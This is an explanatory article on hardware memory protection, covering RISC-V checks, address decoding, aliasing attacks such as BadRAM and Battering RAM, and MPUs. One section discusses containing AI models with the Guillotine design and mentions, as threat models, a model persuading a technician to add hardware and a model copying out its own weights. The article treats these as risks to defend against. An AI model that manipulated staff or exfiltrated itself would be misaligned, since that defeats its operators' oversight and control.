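# Hardware memory access checks and address decoding as limits on what software can read

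## How hardware decides whether a program may read a memory location

Memory protection is the hardware that controls which memory locations a running program can read, change or execute. Mainframes had it in the 1960s, and practically every phone, laptop and server has it now. Operating systems rely on it to keep one program's data away from another's. More recently, people who work on AI security have proposed using it to stop an AI model from reading things its operators want to keep from it, and to stop outsiders from reading the model. Both uses depend on what happens when a processor tries to read a memory location.

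To a program, memory is a long row of numbered bytes, and each byte's number is its address. RISC-V, an instruction set that any chipmaker may use, is a convenient example because its public manuals spell out the rules for these addresses. According to RISC-V's *Introduction*, a 32-bit processor has 2³² addresses and a 64-bit processor has 2⁶⁴, far more than any machine has memory to fill. Some addresses lead to memory chips, some to devices, and some to nothing the program can use.

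### One load instruction from start to finish

A *load* is an instruction that reads memory. For example, the RISC-V instruction `lw a0, 8(a1)` adds 8 to the number in register a1 (a register is a storage slot inside the processor), fetches the four bytes at the resulting address and puts them in register a0. If a1 holds 0x4000, where 0x marks a number in base sixteen, the address is 0x4008. Nothing so far limits which address the program uses, because it can put any number into a1, either by accident or because its author is trying to read somebody else's data.

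Under an ordinary operating system, 0x4008 is a *virtual address*, the program's own number for the location. The *memory management unit* (MMU) translates it into a *physical address*, which the memory system uses to select a location in a chip or device. The MMU uses a *page table*, in which the operating system has recorded where each fixed-size block of memory lies and who may use it. With blocks of 4,096 bytes, 0x4008 is byte 8 of block 4. If the table places block 4 at physical block 0x80123 and permits the program to read it, the physical address is 0x80123008. If the table has no entry for block 4, or the entry does not permit reading, the load causes a *fault*, in which the hardware blocks the access, stops the instruction and transfers control to the operating system.

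The physical address must then pass further checks. RISC-V's *Machine-Level ISA, Version 1.13* specifies two, which run in parallel. One tests whether the address range supports reads, and reads of this width. Chip designers determine some of these properties, and board designers determine others when they choose what to connect. The other check, which is optional, compares the address with a short list of regions, each with its own permissions. (A small processor without an MMU may have only such a list, in a *memory protection unit*.) If either check fails, the processor raises a load access fault. It reports this separately from the page fault that a failed translation causes, so the software that handles the fault can tell the two apart.

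Next, the address goes to the *address decoder*, the logic that activates the one chip or device that should respond. The address 0x80123008 is in main memory's range, so the decoder selects main memory. The memory returns four bytes, and the processor puts them in a0.

After a fault, the load writes nothing to a0, and software determines what happens next. An operating system will often kill the program. But a fault can also occur on a permitted read, because the kernel (the core of the operating system) may have moved the block to disk to free memory. The kernel then brings the block back and restarts the load. Real processors also overlap these steps, store earlier translations for reuse, and begin some reads before it is certain they are needed. These techniques make processors faster, but attackers have found many ways to exploit them.

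### Devices, and reads that go around the CPU

Hardware designers also give devices addresses, so that a program can operate them with the same loads and stores (reads and writes) it uses for memory. Engineers call these devices *memory-mapped*. For example, a load from the address of RISC-V's timer returns the current count. Unlike a load from main memory, a load from a device may have side effects, such as removing a character from an input queue. A check on reads therefore also controls the use of devices, and the hardware must perform it before the read reaches the device.

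Devices such as disk controllers, network cards and graphics chips can also read and write main memory through *direct memory access* (DMA), in which the CPU does not carry out the transfer. The Linux kernel documentation's *Dynamic DMA mapping Guide* describes a buffer, the stretch of memory that holds the data for a transfer, with three different addresses. The kernel's code uses virtual address X, the memory system uses physical address Y, and the device uses address Z, which an *IOMMU* (roughly, an MMU for devices) translates into Y.

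The device's read does not pass through the CPU's MMU. RISC-V's region list does not block it either, because each processor thread has its own list, which restricts only that thread. Without an IOMMU or similar filter, any device that can issue DMA can access the machine's memory, even if the CPU's own checks are perfect.

### Who can change the rules

All of these checks compare an address with rules, so the hardware must also limit who can change the rules. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, published by Saltzer and Schroeder in 1975, describes a very simple example. One register holds a base, the lowest address that the program may use, and a bound, the number of locations it may use from there. With a base of 4000 and a bound of 1000, the program can read location 4500 but not 5200. The check would not protect memory if the program could load a new base into the register,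 so the processor keeps another bit that records whether the running software is privileged, and software can change the register only while that bit is on. An ordinary program can turn the bit on only with an instruction that, in the same step, jumps to a predetermined location in the supervising program.

*Privilege modes* are a more elaborate version of that bit. RISC-V defines three: user mode for applications, supervisor mode for the operating system, and machine mode for firmware. If a program tries something its mode does not permit, the processor raises an exception, which normally passes control to more privileged code. Only machine mode has unrestricted access to the machine. Every RISC-V processor must have machine mode, and the simplest have only that mode, so they have very little protection against a malicious program.

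*Privileged software* is any software allowed to set the access rules: the kernel, the firmware, or a *hypervisor*, which runs several operating systems or workloads on one machine and keeps them separate. It can read nearly any memory location, if necessary by changing the rules first. The rules are also data, and page tables are stored in the same memory they govern. A kernel that let applications write to its page tables would have no protection left, so it must use the access rules to block those writes.

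### A refused read and a missing path

In the load example, wires connected the processor to the data, and a check could block the read. Hardware designers can also prevent a read by leaving out the wires.

*Guillotine* (Mickens, Radway and Netravali, 2025) proposes physically separating memory to contain dangerous AI models. The design divides the processor cores into model cores, which run only the model's code, and hypervisor cores, which run only the supervising software. Each group has its own memory, and the model cores' buses (the wires that carry addresses and data) do not reach the hypervisor's memory. On a normal server, the hypervisor and its guests share memory chips, and an extra layer of page tables keeps the guests out of the hypervisor's memory. *Guillotine* omits that layer from the model cores because they have no path to the hypervisor's memory that would need blocking.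 A hypervisor core does have a private bus into the model's memory, and can read it after halting the model core.

The practical difference lies in what it takes to undo each restriction.

| What stops the read | What would undo it |
|---|---|
| An entry in a page table | The kernel, or anyone who takes over the kernel |
| A region rule on a RISC-V processor | Machine-mode firmware |
| The same rule, locked | A reset, after which firmware can set new rules |
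| A permission that the chip's designers hardwired | A different chip |
| No bus to the data | New wiring or added hardware |

The locked rule applies even to code running in machine mode. But a RISC-V processor comes out of reset in machine mode, normally with its region rules switched off, so whoever supplies the first code to run also sets the rules.

A missing path clearly protects against software bugs better than an access check does. It is also rigid, and it is seldom the only protection, because a program needs a path to something to be useful. Guillotine's model cores still need disks, networks and graphics chips. They write their requests into a region of memory that they share with the hypervisor, and a hypervisor core examines each request, deals with the device and puts the result in the shared region. A mistake in the hypervisor's code could give the model something it should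 not have, even if the buses are still connected as designed. Mickens and colleagues also want people to inspect the machine periodically for added hardware, in case the model has persuaded a technician to attach some.

### Why reading is a separate permission, and why every read needs a check

RISC-V's region rules have separate bits for reading, writing and executing. The locations from which a processor may fetch instructions need not overlap with those that a load may read, so a program can call a routine that it cannot read.

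Separate read and write permissions matter because an improper write damages the data, which somebody may notice, while an improper read leaves the data intact and does harm when the reader uses the copy or passes it on. A single read is enough to compromise a cryptographic key. Rules against writing or executing do not prevent this. In Guillotine, for instance, the hypervisor can lock a model core's MMU so that the model cannot add new executable code. This defends against a model that rewrites itself, but does not protect secrets in memory that the model can read. Designers also cannot always combine permissions as they like. RISC-V's basic region scheme reserves the combination of write without read, so a single ordinary rule cannot let a program write to a region without also letting it read there.

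Memory permissions protect a location only if every read is checked. Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of *complete mediation* requires a check of authority for every access to every object. It covers start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance as well as normal running, and it requires a reliable way to identify the source of each request. DMA without an IOMMU violates this principle because the device's reads bypass the permission check.

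Saltzer and Schroeder were also wary of reusing the result of an earlier check to save time, since the authority may have changed since then. Processors do this anyway. A RISC-V processor, for example, may store the result of a region check along with an address translation, so RISC-V requires firmware that changes a region rule to execute a special synchronising instruction afterwards. If the firmware omits it, the processor may keep using the old permission. RISC-V also applies the region check when the MMU reads the page table.

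### Two opposite uses with AI

A computer that runs a large AI model has a *host* (the CPU and its software) and one or more *AI accelerators* (chips such as GPUs that do most of the arithmetic). The host hands out requests and moves data between its own memory and the accelerators' memory. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from the US standards agency NIST, describes accelerators with their own high-bandwidth memory, which holds working data and model parameters. Those parameters are the *model weights*, the numbers learned in training that make up the model. The largest version of Llama 3.1, an openly available model from Meta, has 405 billion weights, which take up about 810 gigabytes at two bytes each. The hardware treats weights as bytes at addresses, like any other data.

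A model reads memory only through software. Programs on the host and the accelerator issue loads to compute the model's output, and if a system runs code that the model writes, that code issues loads too. Restricting what a model can read therefore means restricting what this software can read. Guillotine is one such proposal. It treats the model's code as untrusted and relies on a trusted hypervisor to inspect everything the model has in memory.

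The opposite use is to restrict who can read the model, possibly including the host. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) want accelerators that can deny the host access to their memory whatever the host's software does. Their *SL5 Standard for AI Security* is a preliminary draft for AI companies that expect attacks by the most capable states. Data would arrive encrypted, and only the accelerator would decrypt it. They say current products fall short. Nvidia's Blackwell accelerators do not control their own memory isolation, which depends on a *trusted execution environment* on the CPU, a hardware-isolated area that even the machine's operating system should not be able to read. Commercial vendors also do not promise to resist physical attacks.

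These two uses can conflict. Guillotine needs supervising software that can read the model's internal state while the model runs, and the SL5 draft calls for hardware that can keep host software from reading that same state. A design could perhaps do both by giving access to one small, verified supervisor and blocking the rest of the host, but someone would then have to decide which software to trust. Both uses also apply to a model that tries to copy its own weights out. Thiergart and colleagues count this as a form of insider threat, although their first draft has no measures specific to it.

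### What a check has to go on

A memory check uses the address, the kind of access (read, write or execute), and the privilege mode of the software or the identity of the core or device that issued the request. It doesn't depend on what the bytes mean, so it doesn't distinguish four bytes of model weights from four bytes of a password.

The check also does not control what happens to the data once the load has finished. Saltzer and Schroeder reserved the word *confinement* for a stronger guarantee, which read permission does not provide, that a borrowed program can use some data but cannot release them. Thiergart and colleagues point to a similar gap in current accelerators, which do not prevent an attacker from combining individually authorised operations into a sequence that extracts data. Mickens and colleagues leave the judgement of a model's behaviour to a separate detector, which they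 only sketch. A check can keep a model from reading a password file stored at an address its software cannot reach, but it cannot pick out a password in a document the model is allowed to read.

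## How address decoding determines which memory can be reached

In one of the last steps of a load, the address decoder activates the chip or device that should respond. In a very simple computer, the decoder is a few logic gates, and their wiring limits what any program can read, even if the computer has no access rules.

### A decoder with eight select lines

In a small computer with 16-bit addresses, a program can address 65,536 locations. The decoder might use the top three bits of each address to activate one of eight wires, called *select lines*. Each line leads to one chip or device, which responds only while its line is active. The other 13 bits go to all the chips and pick out one of up to 8,192 bytes in the selected chip.

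| Top three bits | Addresses | What the select line leads to |
|---|---|---|
| 000 | 0x0000–0x1FFF | Program memory |
| 001 | 0x2000–0x3FFF | Working memory |
| 010 | 0x4000–0x5FFF | A small memory chip with 2,048 bytes |
| 011 | 0x6000–0x7FFF | Display |
| 100 | 0x8000–0x9FFF | Keyboard |
| 101 | 0xA000–0xBFFF | Nothing |
| 110 | 0xC000–0xDFFF | Network |
| 111 | 0xE000–0xFFFF | Start-up code |

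If a program reads address 0x2123, the top three bits are 001, so the decoder selects working memory. The remaining bits are 0x123, or 291 in decimal, so the chip returns the byte at offset 291.

Suppose the designer has soldered a chip containing an encryption key to the board, intending it for line 5 (101 in binary), but has left that line unconnected and wired the chip's select pin permanently to "off". A program that reads 0xA123 activates line 5 and gets no response. The processor reads a meaningless value from whatever voltages happen to be on the data wires, and a computer this simple does not raise a fault.

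No instruction can read the key, in any privilege mode, because all 65,536 addresses map to something else. Guillotine's separate buses apply the same idea to a whole memory. An attacker would have to add a wire or find another connection to the chip, such as a test port, to read the key. A key that nothing can read is useless, so in practice the designer would have to connect the chip to something, perhaps a separate encryption processor.

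### One chip at several addresses

Line 2 leads to the chip with 2,048 bytes, which needs only 11 address bits to pick a byte, so it has no pins for the other two of the 13 bits. The addresses 0x4010, 0x4810, 0x5010 and 0x5810 differ only in those two bits, so all four reach the same byte.

In *partial decoding*, the decoder ignores some address bits, so different physical addresses reach the same memory cells, an effect called *aliasing*. With k ignored bits, each byte has 2ᵏ addresses. Designers of small computers often accept aliasing because decoding every bit takes extra circuitry.

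Partial address decoding ignores some address bits, so the same memory can appear at several addresses. This becomes a problem when someone adds access rules. If a rule blocks reads from 0x4000 to 0x47FF, a program can still read the same 2,048 bytes from 0x4800 to 0x4FFF. The check works as designed, but the rule covers only one of the four address ranges that reach the data. The designer must either write rules for all four or add circuitry to decode the ignored bits.

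### Address maps and filters in modern chips

Modern chips usually keep at least part of their address map in registers, which might hold a base and a size for each device or memory. The hardware checks whether an address falls within that range, subtracts the base and sends the result to the device. Firmware fills in the registers at startup, which lets a manufacturer put the same processor into machines with different amounts of memory. But software that can write to these registers can add a device or memory that the firmware left out of the map, which it couldn't do if the wiring were missing.

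A plain decoder also treats an address the same way whichever core or device sent it. This can cause problems in a phone or a car, where processors, graphics units and DMA devices often share one memory. *System-Level Isolation for Mixed-Criticality RISC-V SoCs* (Cunha, Martins and colleagues, 2026) describes how an application can get around the processor's checks by setting up a DMA device to access restricted memory on its behalf. If each request carries a label identifying its source, a filter in front of the memory can block this, because it checks every request that arrives there.

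Arm's TrustZone divides a chip's software into a secure world, which typically holds keys, and a normal world, which runs an operating system such as Linux. Each request carries one bit that marks it as secure or non-secure, and a *TrustZone address space controller* checks the bit and the address against a list of regions. The version described in Arm's *CoreLink TrustZone Address Space Controller TZC-380 Technical Reference Manual* (2010) has up to 16 regions, each with separate permissions for secure reads, secure writes, non-secure reads and non-secure writes.

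When regions overlap, the highest-numbered match applies. In the manual's example map, region 1 opens the first 64 megabytes to both the secure and normal worlds, and region 9 reserves 512 kilobytes of them, starting at 0x3E80000, for the secure world. A read of 0x3E80010 falls in both regions, so region 9 applies, and the filter allows the read only if it comes from the secure world.

When the TZC-380 blocks a read, it returns zeros. Software can also configure it to send an error response or raise an interrupt. Without one of these, the program cannot easily distinguish a blocked read from memory that contains zeros.

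By default, this filter forwards the address to the memory before it finishes the check, and withholds the data if the check fails. Waiting would add a clock cycle. Early forwarding is harmless for ordinary memory, but a refused read might still have a side effect on a device. Arm describes this as a potential security risk and lets software turn the feature off.

One bit cannot distinguish a graphics unit from a network card if both belong to the normal world. A later Arm filter, the TZC-400, therefore also uses an identifier for the requester. RISC-V's proposed *IOPMP* (input/output physical memory protection) relies entirely on such identifiers. It assigns a number to each device, or to a group of devices with the same permissions. A table maps each number to the *memory domains* that its devices may use, and each domain is a group of address ranges with their permissions.

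For example, suppose a network card has number 3, which may use only the domain that contains the network buffers. If the card requests an address where the firmware keeps keys, the IOPMP finds no matching range in that domain and refuses the request. The card receives either a bus error or invalid data, depending on the configuration.

Cunha and colleagues built an IOPMP and measured the delay with a DMA device that transferred one word at a time. The IOPMP added three clock cycles in the best case, plus one for each further domain it had to search, so a match in the eighth domain added ten. They also built the checker from Worlds, another RISC-V proposal. This checker tests all its rules at once and always added two cycles. A fixed delay is easier to plan for in a system with strict deadlines, such as a car's brakes.

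The IOPMP specification lets chipmakers assign the identifiers, and their choices can limit what the filter does. In NXP's S32G processors, for instance, the Cortex-A53 cores within a cluster share identifiers, so a filter cannot let one of these cores read a region while refusing another.

### Locking the map

The filter's rules are stored in registers that have addresses too, so Arm warns that only processors in the secure state should be able to reach them. The TZC-380 can also lock its rules. Firmware selects which regions to lock, the chip activates a lock signal, and no software can change the settings for those regions until the next reset. In Arm's example map, the region that holds the secure operating system's kernel is locked, but a region for shared buffers is left unlocked because software regularly switches it between the secure and non-secure worlds.

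If the map stays writable, its protection depends on the security of the software that can change it. Cunha and colleagues point out that the trusted operating system in a TrustZone design keeps control of the filter at runtime. An attacker who takes over that system can therefore change the permissions for the whole chip. RISC-V International expects the software that controls the IOPMP to typically run in machine mode. The Worlds proposal also allows a separate security processor to set the rules at boot and lock them, so that taking over the main processor's firmware would not be enough to change them.

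Locking memory access rules does not help if the rules are wrong. sigma star (2026) investigated such a case on NXP's i.MX 8M chips, where OP-TEE, a secure-world operating system that often holds secret keys, had not properly closed off its own memory from Linux. Locking those rules would only have made the mistake harder to correct.

### BadRAM

All of these filters compare physical addresses, so they are reliable only if their rules cover every physical address that leads to the protected cells. In December 2024, Jesse De Meulemeester, Luca Wilke and colleagues published *BadRAM*, an attack that violates this condition on servers. Wilke reprints the paper in *Security Analysis of Confidential VMs on Modern Server Architectures* (2025).

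Main memory has its own decoding stage. The cells in a memory module form grids of rows and columns, and the memory controller converts each physical address into a position in one of these grids. To do this, the controller needs the module's size and layout, which the manufacturer stores in a small chip on the module. The firmware reads this chip at startup and configures the controller to match.

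The researchers changed the stored size to twice the real one. The controller then used one more address bit than the module has, and the module ignored it, so two physical addresses led to each cell. The same aliasing occurred with the 2,048-byte chip in the small computer, but here an attacker created it on purpose. The processor treats the two addresses as unrelated, so a rule that protects one does not protect the other.

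The equipment cost about $10. The attacker needs administrator rights on the server and brief, one-time physical access to one memory module, which a dishonest employee or someone in the supply chain might have. The attacker can do the rest remotely. The researchers also found at least two consumer modules with no write protection on the configuration chip, which suggests that physical access is sometimes unnecessary.

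The worst damage was to SEV-SNP, AMD's trusted execution environment for virtual machines. It lets cloud customers run virtual machines on servers whose hypervisors they do not trust. The processor encrypts each virtual machine's memory, and a protected table records which pages belong to these machines and where each page should appear. The hypervisor can read the encrypted bytes, but the hardware blocks it from writing to those pages or to the table.

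The researchers could write to both through the aliases. They could corrupt a virtual machine's data, replace it with older encrypted data, or swap two of its pages. Most seriously, they broke *attestation*, the hardware's signed statement of which firmware and software it is running. SEV-SNP bases this statement on a hash, a short fingerprint of the virtual machine's initial contents. The researchers started a virtual machine with a backdoor and replaced its encrypted hash with one they had saved from the genuine version. A customer who checked the attestation would see nothing wrong and send the machine the key to its encrypted disk, which the backdoor would pass to the attacker.

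An attacker who reads a protected page through an alias still gets encrypted bytes, which SEV-SNP's hypervisor could read anyway. The disk's contents leaked because SEV-SNP relied on an access rule to prevent writes, and its encryption cannot detect that someone has put old data back. A system may therefore have to prevent writes to keep data confidential.

### Why some designs resisted

Wilke and colleagues also tested three Intel designs: the original SGX, the newer Scalable SGX, and TDX. Both versions of SGX isolate individual programs or parts of them. TDX isolates virtual machines, as SEV-SNP does.

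| Design | What the aliases allowed | What prevented more |
|---|---|---|
| AMD SEV-SNP before the fix | Reading, changing and replaying encrypted data | – |
| Original Intel SGX | Reading encrypted data, which revealed where a program was writing | Encryption that detects changed or old data |
| Intel Scalable SGX | No access to protected data | A mark stored with the data, and an alias check at boot |
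| Intel TDX | No access to protected data | The same two methods, with a check that appears to cover all memory |

Original SGX uses a new counter value every time it writes to protected memory, and stores the root of a tree of integrity checks inside the processor, where a manipulated memory module cannot change it. However, the design slows memory-intensive work by up to 14% and protects only 128 or 256 megabytes, far less than the 810 gigabytes of weights in the largest Llama 3.1 model.

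Scalable SGX dropped these cryptographic guarantees to protect up to 512 gigabytes per processor. Instead, the memory controller stores an extra bit alongside each piece of protected data in the module, so it finds the bit whichever address a request uses. When the researchers tried to read protected memory through an alias, they got zeros.

Scalable SGX also checks at boot that no two addresses within its protected range are aliases of each other. When the researchers created such aliases, the server did not start its operating system. With TDX, the server started, but they could not turn on TDX. They could not test Arm's comparable design, CCA, because the hardware was not yet available. Based on its documentation, they thought it would need an alias check too.

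Trusted firmware can do such a check quickly by testing one address bit at a time, since writing to and reading from every address would take too long on a large server. It writes a random value to one address and reads from another that differs only in that bit. If the same value comes back, the module is not using the bit.

### AMD's fix, and aliases created by software

AMD adopted this remedy in new firmware that looks for aliases at startup. *Undermining Integrity Features of SEV-SNP with Memory Aliasing*, AMD's bulletin of 10 December 2024, lists third- and fourth-generation EPYC server processors as affected and rates the problem as medium severity. A bit in the attestation report shows that the search has finished since the last reset and found no aliases, so a customer can refuse to send secrets to a server that has not passed. AMD also recommends memory modules with a locked configuration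 chip. According to SecurityWeek, the researchers verified that the updates resolve the issue.

Many other computers still had no such check. In August 2026, researchers from Birmingham and Durham presented *Download More RAM*, which creates aliases on Windows 11 PCs using software alone. It let them read and change any memory on the machine, including areas that Windows protects from its own kernel. The University of Birmingham's *Attackers can bypass Microsoft's flagship Windows security defences without physical access* (2026) names three manufacturers, Corsair, G.Skill and ADATA, each with at least one product line that has an unprotected configuration chip.

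The attacker must already have privileged access, according to Help Net Security's *Windows 11's strongest security defenses can be bypassed without a screwdriver*. Secure Boot, a feature that restricts which software can run at startup, blocks the attack in its current form. Microsoft released mitigations in April 2026.

On Arm processors, an attacker may not need privileged access to exploit aliasing. In *DisARMed*, Henes, Bowden and colleagues (2026) used aliasing from an ordinary program to compromise both the Linux kernel and TrustZone. They also built an alias check, which added about one second to startup. That delay seems small for preventing an attack that can bypass every other memory check on the machine.

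### Battering RAM

A check at startup cannot find aliases that appear later. The BadRAM paper had warned that an attacker with modified hardware could hide aliases until the check was over, and in autumn 2025 largely the same researchers did this with *Battering RAM*. They built an *interposer*, a small circuit board that goes between the processor and the memory module. The interposer behaves normally at startup, and a switch later makes it redirect protected addresses to locations the attacker controls, according to the researchers' statement quoted in The Hacker News (2025).

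KU Leuven, where some of the researchers work, puts the interposer's cost at less than 50 euros. Earlier researchers attacked SGX with a commercial interposer that cost $170,000, and they used it only to record which addresses the processor was accessing.

Battering RAM defeated designs that had withstood BadRAM. Intel (2025) acknowledges that the attack gave the researchers arbitrary read and write access to SGX-protected memory, and Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025) reports that they could also falsify SEV-SNP's attestation. Battering RAM has a narrower range of targets than BadRAM, because it works only with DDR4, an older type of memory. Among Intel processors, it affects only third-generation Xeons, according to Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025).

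AMD states in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* (2025) that the attack is outside SEV-SNP's published threat model, the list of attacks that AMD designed it to resist, and that AMD plans no mitigation. AMD's earlier technical paper on SEV-SNP likewise excluded attacks on the memory bus of a running machine, on the grounds that they are "very complex and require a significant level of local access and resources". The attacker still needs access to the inside of the server, but the device costs less than 50 euros, so the argument about resources is hard to maintain.

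Intel also considers physical attacks out of scope, and according to SecurityWeek no software or firmware update can fix the problem. A customer worried about a cloud provider's technicians therefore has to rely on locks, cameras and staff checks at the data centre. The encryption in original SGX would detect old or altered data even if someone had tampered with the memory hardware. Academic researchers have proposed versions of this encryption that cover more memory, but no manufacturer had adopted one when the BadRAM paper came out.

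## Memory protection units and region registers

A *memory protection unit* (MPU) sits inside a processor and checks that processor's own memory requests, whereas a filter in front of the memory checks requests from many cores and devices. The MPU can stop a forbidden read before it reaches the bus. MPUs are common in microcontrollers, which are small processors used in products such as door locks, car parts and security chips, and which usually have no MMU. The simplest forerunner of the MPU was a pair of registers.

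### Base and bound registers

In Saltzer and Schroeder's example of a base and a bound, the program used physical addresses. In a common variant, the program's addresses start at zero, and the hardware treats each one as an offset into the program's own block of memory. On every access, the processor does two things:

1. It compares the offset with the bound (also called the limit), and faults if the offset is not below it.
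2. It adds the base to the offset and uses the sum as the physical address.

Suppose the base is 0x30000 and the limit is 0x5000. A read of 0x1200 passes because 0x1200 is below 0x5000, and the processor reads physical address 0x31200. A read of 0x6100 fails. Without the limit check, the processor would have read 0x36100, which may belong to another program.

The hardware treats offsets as unsigned, so a single comparison with the limit is enough. Subtracting below zero wraps around to a very large offset, which fails the check. The last byte of a multi-byte load must also be below the limit, so a four-byte read at 0x4FFE fails if the limit is 0x5000.

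Since the hardware adds the base, the operating system can move a program by copying its memory and changing one register. But the program gets a single block with a single set of permissions, so the system cannot make the code read-only and the data writable, and two programs cannot share a library unless their blocks overlap.

### Storage keys and fetch protection

IBM's System/360 mainframes of the 1960s attached the protection to the memory instead. The hardware divided main memory into blocks of 2,048 bytes and kept a five-bit *storage key* for each block. Four of the bits held a number from 0 to 15. The running program had its own number in a register that only privileged software could change. If the two numbers matched, the program could use the block. A program with the number 0, normally the operating system, could use every block.

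The fifth bit controls *fetch protection*, IBM's term for protection against reading. For example, if a program with the number 3 tries to use a block with the number 5, the hardware always refuses writes, but it refuses reads only when the fifth bit is 1.

Write protection was optional, and fetch protection was an optional addition to it. On a machine with only write protection, a faulty program could not damage its neighbours' data, but it could read all of it. That was probably acceptable when the main worry was accidents, but it became less acceptable once many users shared a machine at the same time. IBM advertised protection against unauthorised reading as a feature of the Model 67, its System/360 model for time-sharing.

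Unlike many later designs, storage keys also applied to transfers by input and output devices. Each transfer carried a key, which the hardware compared with the block's key, so software could not use a device to get around the check. But a four-bit key has only 16 possible values, and 0 was reserved for the operating system, so the keys could keep at most 15 programs apart.

IBM still uses the scheme. Its *Storage protection*, part of the documentation for the mainframe operating system z/OS, describes a seven-bit key for each four-kilobyte block, with one bit that still determines whether the hardware checks reads.

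### Regions on Arm's Armv8-M

According to Arm (2022), chip designers choose how many regions the MPU in an Armv8-M microcontroller has. Current processors allow up to 16, and most systems have eight. A region can range from 32 bytes to the whole four-gigabyte address space, but it must start and end on a multiple of 32 bytes.

Suppose the kernel has set up three regions for a task, meaning one of the programs it runs:

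| Region | Addresses | Contents | Permissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0x00010000–0x00017FFF | The task's code | Read and execute, any software |
| 1 | 0x20004000–0x200047FF | The task's data | Read and write, any software |
| 2 | 0x20000000–0x20003FFF | The kernel's data | Read and write, privileged software only |

When the task reads 0x20004010, the address falls only in region 1, and the region's permissions allow the read. Reading 0x20000100, which is in region 2, causes a fault because the task is not privileged. The processor records the address, so the kernel can log what the task tried to read.

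A read of 0x20004800 matches no region and also causes a fault. If the control bit PRIVDEFENA is on, the processor applies its built-in memory map when privileged software accesses an address outside every region, so the kernel can reach memory without using up regions for it. An access to an address that matches two regions causes a fault regardless of which software made it.

The permissions are fairly coarse. CMSIS's *armv8m_mpu.h*, a file that programmers use to set up these regions, offers three choices: read-only or writable, privileged software only or any software, and executable or not. None of them turns reading off, so privileged software can read every region on the list, and the task can read any code it can run.

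By default, the processor bypasses the MPU while it runs the handlers for its most serious faults, so that they still work if the kernel has misconfigured the regions. Most accesses from an attached debugger also bypass the MPU, so someone who can connect to the debug port may be able to read a secret that no task can, unless the manufacturer has closed the port.

### RISC-V's physical memory protection

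RISC-V calls its region list *physical memory protection* (PMP). A processor can have 0, 16 or 64 entries, and only machine mode can change them. Each entry consists of an address register and a configuration byte, whose layout appears in *RISC-V Privileged Architectures* (2021):

| Bits | Name | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | L | Locks the entry and applies it to machine mode |
| 6–5 | – | Always zero |
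| 4–3 | A | How to interpret the address register |
| 2 | X | Permits execution |
| 1 | W | Permits writing |
| 0 | R | Permits reading |

The A field has four values. A value of 0 switches the entry off. With 1, the region runs from the address in the preceding entry's register up to the address in this one. With 2, the region is exactly four bytes long. With 3, it is a *naturally aligned power-of-two region*, or NAPOT, meaning its size is a power of two and its start address is a multiple of that size.

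The processor checks each access against the lowest-numbered entry that covers any of its bytes. If that entry does not cover all of them, the access fails regardless of the entry's permissions. Otherwise, the entry's R, W or X bit determines whether the access succeeds, except that machine-mode accesses always succeed when the entry is unlocked.

When no PMP entry matches an address, memory accesses from machine mode succeed, and those from the operating system and applications fail. On a chip that has PMP, firmware that leaves every entry off therefore blocks all other software from accessing memory. This default is safe for keeping applications out of memory, but it doesn't protect against bugs in the firmware.

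### A read-only region of 64 KiB

For example, firmware can use one NAPOT entry to let applications read, but not change, the 64 KiB (65,536 bytes) starting at 0x20000000.

The address register leaves out the lowest two bits of the address, so the start becomes 0x20000000 ÷ 4 = 0x08000000. Because the start is a multiple of 64 KiB, the lowest 14 bits of this number are zero, and RISC-V uses them to store the size. A register ending in 0 means 8 bytes, one ending in 01 means 16, and one ending in 011 means 32, so *n* ones after the last zero mean a region of 2ⁿ⁺³ bytes.

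Since 64 KiB is 2¹⁶ bytes, *n* must be 13. Thirteen binary ones are 0x1FFF, so the firmware writes 0x08000000 + 0x1FFF = 0x08001FFF to the address register. This agrees with the encoding table in RISC-V's current specification. The configuration byte needs A = 3 and R = 1, with all other fields zero, which gives 00011001 in binary, or 0x19.

To use the entry, the processor ignores the thirteen ones, the zero above them and the two bits that the register leaves out, which makes 16 bits in all. It compares only the rest of the address, which must equal 0x2000. If this is the only active entry, an application that reads four bytes gets these results:

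| Address | Without the last 16 bits | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0x20000010 | 0x2000 | Allowed, because the entry matches and R is 1 |
| 0x20010000 | 0x2001 | Fault, because no entry matches |
| 0x2000FFFE | 0x2000 for two bytes, 0x2001 for the other two | Fault, because the entry covers only half the read |

Some processors split the third read into smaller reads and check each one separately. The application still gets a fault because at least one of the smaller reads is outside the region.

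### Priority and the lock bit

If the first 4 KiB of the region contain a key that applications should not read, the firmware can put a smaller entry with no permissions in front of the larger one. By the same arithmetic, 4 KiB needs nine ones, so entry 0 gets the address register 0x080001FF and the configuration byte 0x18, and the 64 KiB region moves to entry 1. A read of 0x20000010 now matches entry 0 first and fails. If the entries were in the opposite order, the read would match the 64 KiB entry first and the key would be readable.

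The hardware must also implement the priority correctly. A bug report on GitHub, *Possible ISA incompliance in PMP*, describes a RISC-V core that checked an entry's permissions before checking whether the address matched. The core skipped any entry that did not permit the read and allowed the read if a later entry permitted it, so entry 0 would not have protected the key on that core.

When regions overlap, Arm's older Armv7-M gives priority to the highest-numbered region, while RISC-V gives priority to the lowest. Armv8-M doesn't allow overlaps. Because of these differences, code that sets up regions safely on one chip can expose data on another.

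An application's write to the 64 KiB region fails, but a write from machine mode succeeds because the entry is unlocked. If the firmware sets the L bit, which changes 0x19 to 0x99, the region becomes read-only for machine mode too, until the next reset. If a locked region uses the preceding entry's address as its lower end, the lock also covers that address, since changing it would move the region.

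In basic PMP, a rule restricts machine mode only if it is locked, and a locked rule cannot be changed before a reset. Locked rules therefore do not suit memory that is reassigned from one program to another, and firmware normally has full access to the memory of the applications it starts. RISC-V International's *Smepmp Extension for PMP Enhancements* describes an extension that lets a chip restrict what machine mode can read and execute in memory that belongs to less privileged software.

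### Few regions and awkward sizes

HighTec's *The Memory Protection Unit* describes how PXROS-HR, a commercial operating system, divides up the eight regions of an Armv7-M chip. One region covers code and constants that all tasks can read, and two cover the running task's own data. That leaves only five for everything else the task may use, such as shared buffers and devices.

Excluding a small secret from a larger area uses up regions. On RISC-V, it takes one extra entry. On Armv8-M, where overlapping regions cause faults, the kernel has to describe the memory on either side of the secret as two separate regions.

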